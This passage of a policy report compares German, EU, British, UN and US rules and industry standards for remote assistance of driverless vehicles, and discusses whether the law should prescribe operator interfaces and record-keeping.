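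The law requires a human to approve a particular class of manoeuvre. It does not require the operator to confirm that approval, so she could still approve the crossing with a slip of the mouse.

The Act also contains the clearest duty to refuse a dangerous instruction. The car must check a manoeuvre that the operator specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition instead. This duty would cover an instruction to pull out in front of a van. It less clearly covers an error like the one in Austin, where the operator answered a question about the bus's signals rather than specifying a manoeuvre. The duty also depends on the car detecting the danger.

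| Matter | EU regulation 2022/1426 | German Road Traffic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The operator may assist but not drive | She may approve or specify a manoeuvre, or deactivate the system |
| Refusal | The system keeps the driving task throughout | The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people |
| What the operator sees | Views of the interior and the surroundings | Proposed manoeuvres and the data needed to judge them |
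| Vehicles per operator | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Records | The vehicle's requests and the operator's inputs | Approved manoeuvres, commands sent to the car, and the delay and bandwidth of the link |

Germany's requirement to store the delay helps investigators work out after an incident how old the operator's picture was. Neither set of records necessarily includes the picture itself.

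A separate German ordinance has permitted remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025. The trial is due to last five years.

### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a scheme to license companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board. The Act does not set requirements for an operator's screen. Ministers must set out the companies' duties in secondary legislation, and the government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects new United Nations rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

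### The United Nations regulation

A UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

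Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before late January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

The regulation contains little on remote assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a website summary of a UN working paper, counts 19 references to "remote" functions in the text, but only "remote termination" is defined. According to a proposed guidance note, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing. Both apply when the vehicle needs support with decisions, such as whether to overtake, while its own system continues driving. The drafters had earlier failed to agree on definitions.

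For everything else, the regulation relies on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. At a UN session in March, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the new texts depend more on the safety case, the company's safety management and on-road monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A company could therefore include a confirmation gate in its safety case or argue that its vehicles are safe without one.

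Two further proposals show how loosely the regulation binds the company to its description of remote assistance. One draft of the guidance counted a departure from the remote interaction described in the safety case as a failure to meet the driving requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises a proposal to delete that item because the driving requirements contain no such rule. The second proposal, which the drafters accepted in amended form, concerns reports of cases where a vehicle needed remote interaction to get through a situation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it gives no guidance on how to report them, so companies may count such cases differently. That would repeat the problem May Mobility raised about comparing request rates.

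Remote assistance is on the agenda for the next phase. The working group for that phase first meets on 7 December 2026, and drafts are due by January 2029. In October, Britain proposed sorting remote support into termination, fleet management, assistance and driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also proposed agreeing on definitions before considering new requirements, such as how a vehicle must behave when the support it expects doesn't come, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut.

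### The United States

No federal standard governs remote assistance. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reviews the agency's work on automated vehicles up to July, and none of the rules it lists is about remote operators. In March, NHTSA started work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. These could eventually cover how a vehicle handles an operator's answer, but any federal standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms. It would be hard to test objectively whether an operator received a clear warning, but easier to test whether the vehicle stays stopped when the operator's answer contradicts a visible stop arm.

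Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to develop a national performance standard. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. The update may include a chapter called "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight". The comment period is due to run until 31 July 2027.

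Markey's investigation has produced the most detailed case in Congress for federal rules on remote operators. His office's report is not a bill and contains no draft standard.

States have regulated some parts of the remote operator's job. California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required manufacturers to train their remote operators and to provide a link that let an operator follow a car's location and status and talk to its passengers. A later California law, effective July 2026, lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. It also requires a voice link between emergency workers near the car and a remote operator. These provisions make it easier to reach an operator and to hold the company accountable, but they do not specify which actions the operator's screen offers.

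### Industry standards

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, published its voluntary best practice on remote assistance, AVSC-I-04-2023, in November 2023. The consortium's director, Darcyne Foldenauer, told AutoVision News that it covers collecting sensor data, what triggers a request and how the assistant can respond, along with ideas for training the assistant. It gives assistance no safety-critical role, so the assistant is not expected to notice a danger and step in. In its road-works example, the vehicle requests confirmation before driving on the shoulder. This human approval is much like the German one, but the best practice does not oblige a company to require approval for every such manoeuvre. Foldenauer said the consortium keeps its documents "very open" so that any manufacturer, developer or fleet operator can use them, and each organisation decides for itself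 which regulations apply.

Koopman told the same outlet that the document was useful and timely, and that frequent requests for help raise doubts about cost, not safety. He saw a danger in a vehicle that fails to detect that it has misread a situation and so doesn't request help. The Austin case shows a second danger, since the vehicle requested help but received a wrong answer.

An international document, ISO/PAS 26361, is in preparation. Those who want the UN rules to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention have offered to supply definitions developed alongside it. Shared definitions would let regulators compare companies, although definitions alone do not specify when an operator should be warned.

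### Should the law prescribe the interface?

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that each company now chooses its own safety threshold. The office wants clear benchmarks before fleets grow further, and much stricter safeguards for driverless cars than for cars with a person behind the wheel. Common rules could also stop competitors from undercutting a careful company by leaving out checks to save staff time.

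It is hard to know what the rules should require, because experiments with remote operators have not yet shown which delays are dangerous or which safeguards prevent the most errors. Suppose a law required a second click for every manoeuvre, and operators stopped reading the prompts. Correcting the law would take longer than updating the software.

Detailed vehicle requirements can outlast their purpose. According to a US Federal Register notice (2026), many federal standards specify hardware suited to the technology of the 1970s or 1980s. NHTSA is proposing to exempt driverless vehicles without manual controls from standards for windscreen wipers and defrosting, which exist to give a human driver a clear view. A rule that fixed the layout of a remote operator's screen could become outdated even faster as the mix of requests operators receive changes.

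For this reason, many officials prefer to regulate results. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft UN rules' focus on performance-based requirements. But this approach protects people only if someone tests the relevant performance. A safety case could show that a car avoids obstacles without addressing what happens when an operator misreads a signal. The EU's requirement to assess operator errors is better in this respect because it identifies the hazard without prescribing a remedy.

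For vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards, NHTSA sets a permanent condition of continuing oversight and adds more specific operating terms that it can change as the technology develops or problems appear. For remote assistance, such terms might require a second operator to approve passing a stopped school bus until the company's records showed that the car reliably rejected an operator's wrong answer. This approach doesn't cover a robotaxi that already meets the standards and needs no exemption.

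The case for detailed rules is strongest for record-keeping. A regulator can require a company to record the question sent to the operator, the picture she saw, the actions she could choose from, her answer and what the car then did, without knowing which interface is best. The EU and Germany already require parts of this. Without the picture, investigators may be unable to tell whether an operator overlooked a school bus's stop arm or never had a clear view of it. Storing the picture costs money, and it raises privacy concerns because the cameras film passengers and passers-by, so a rule would also need to limit who can see the pictures and how long they are kept.
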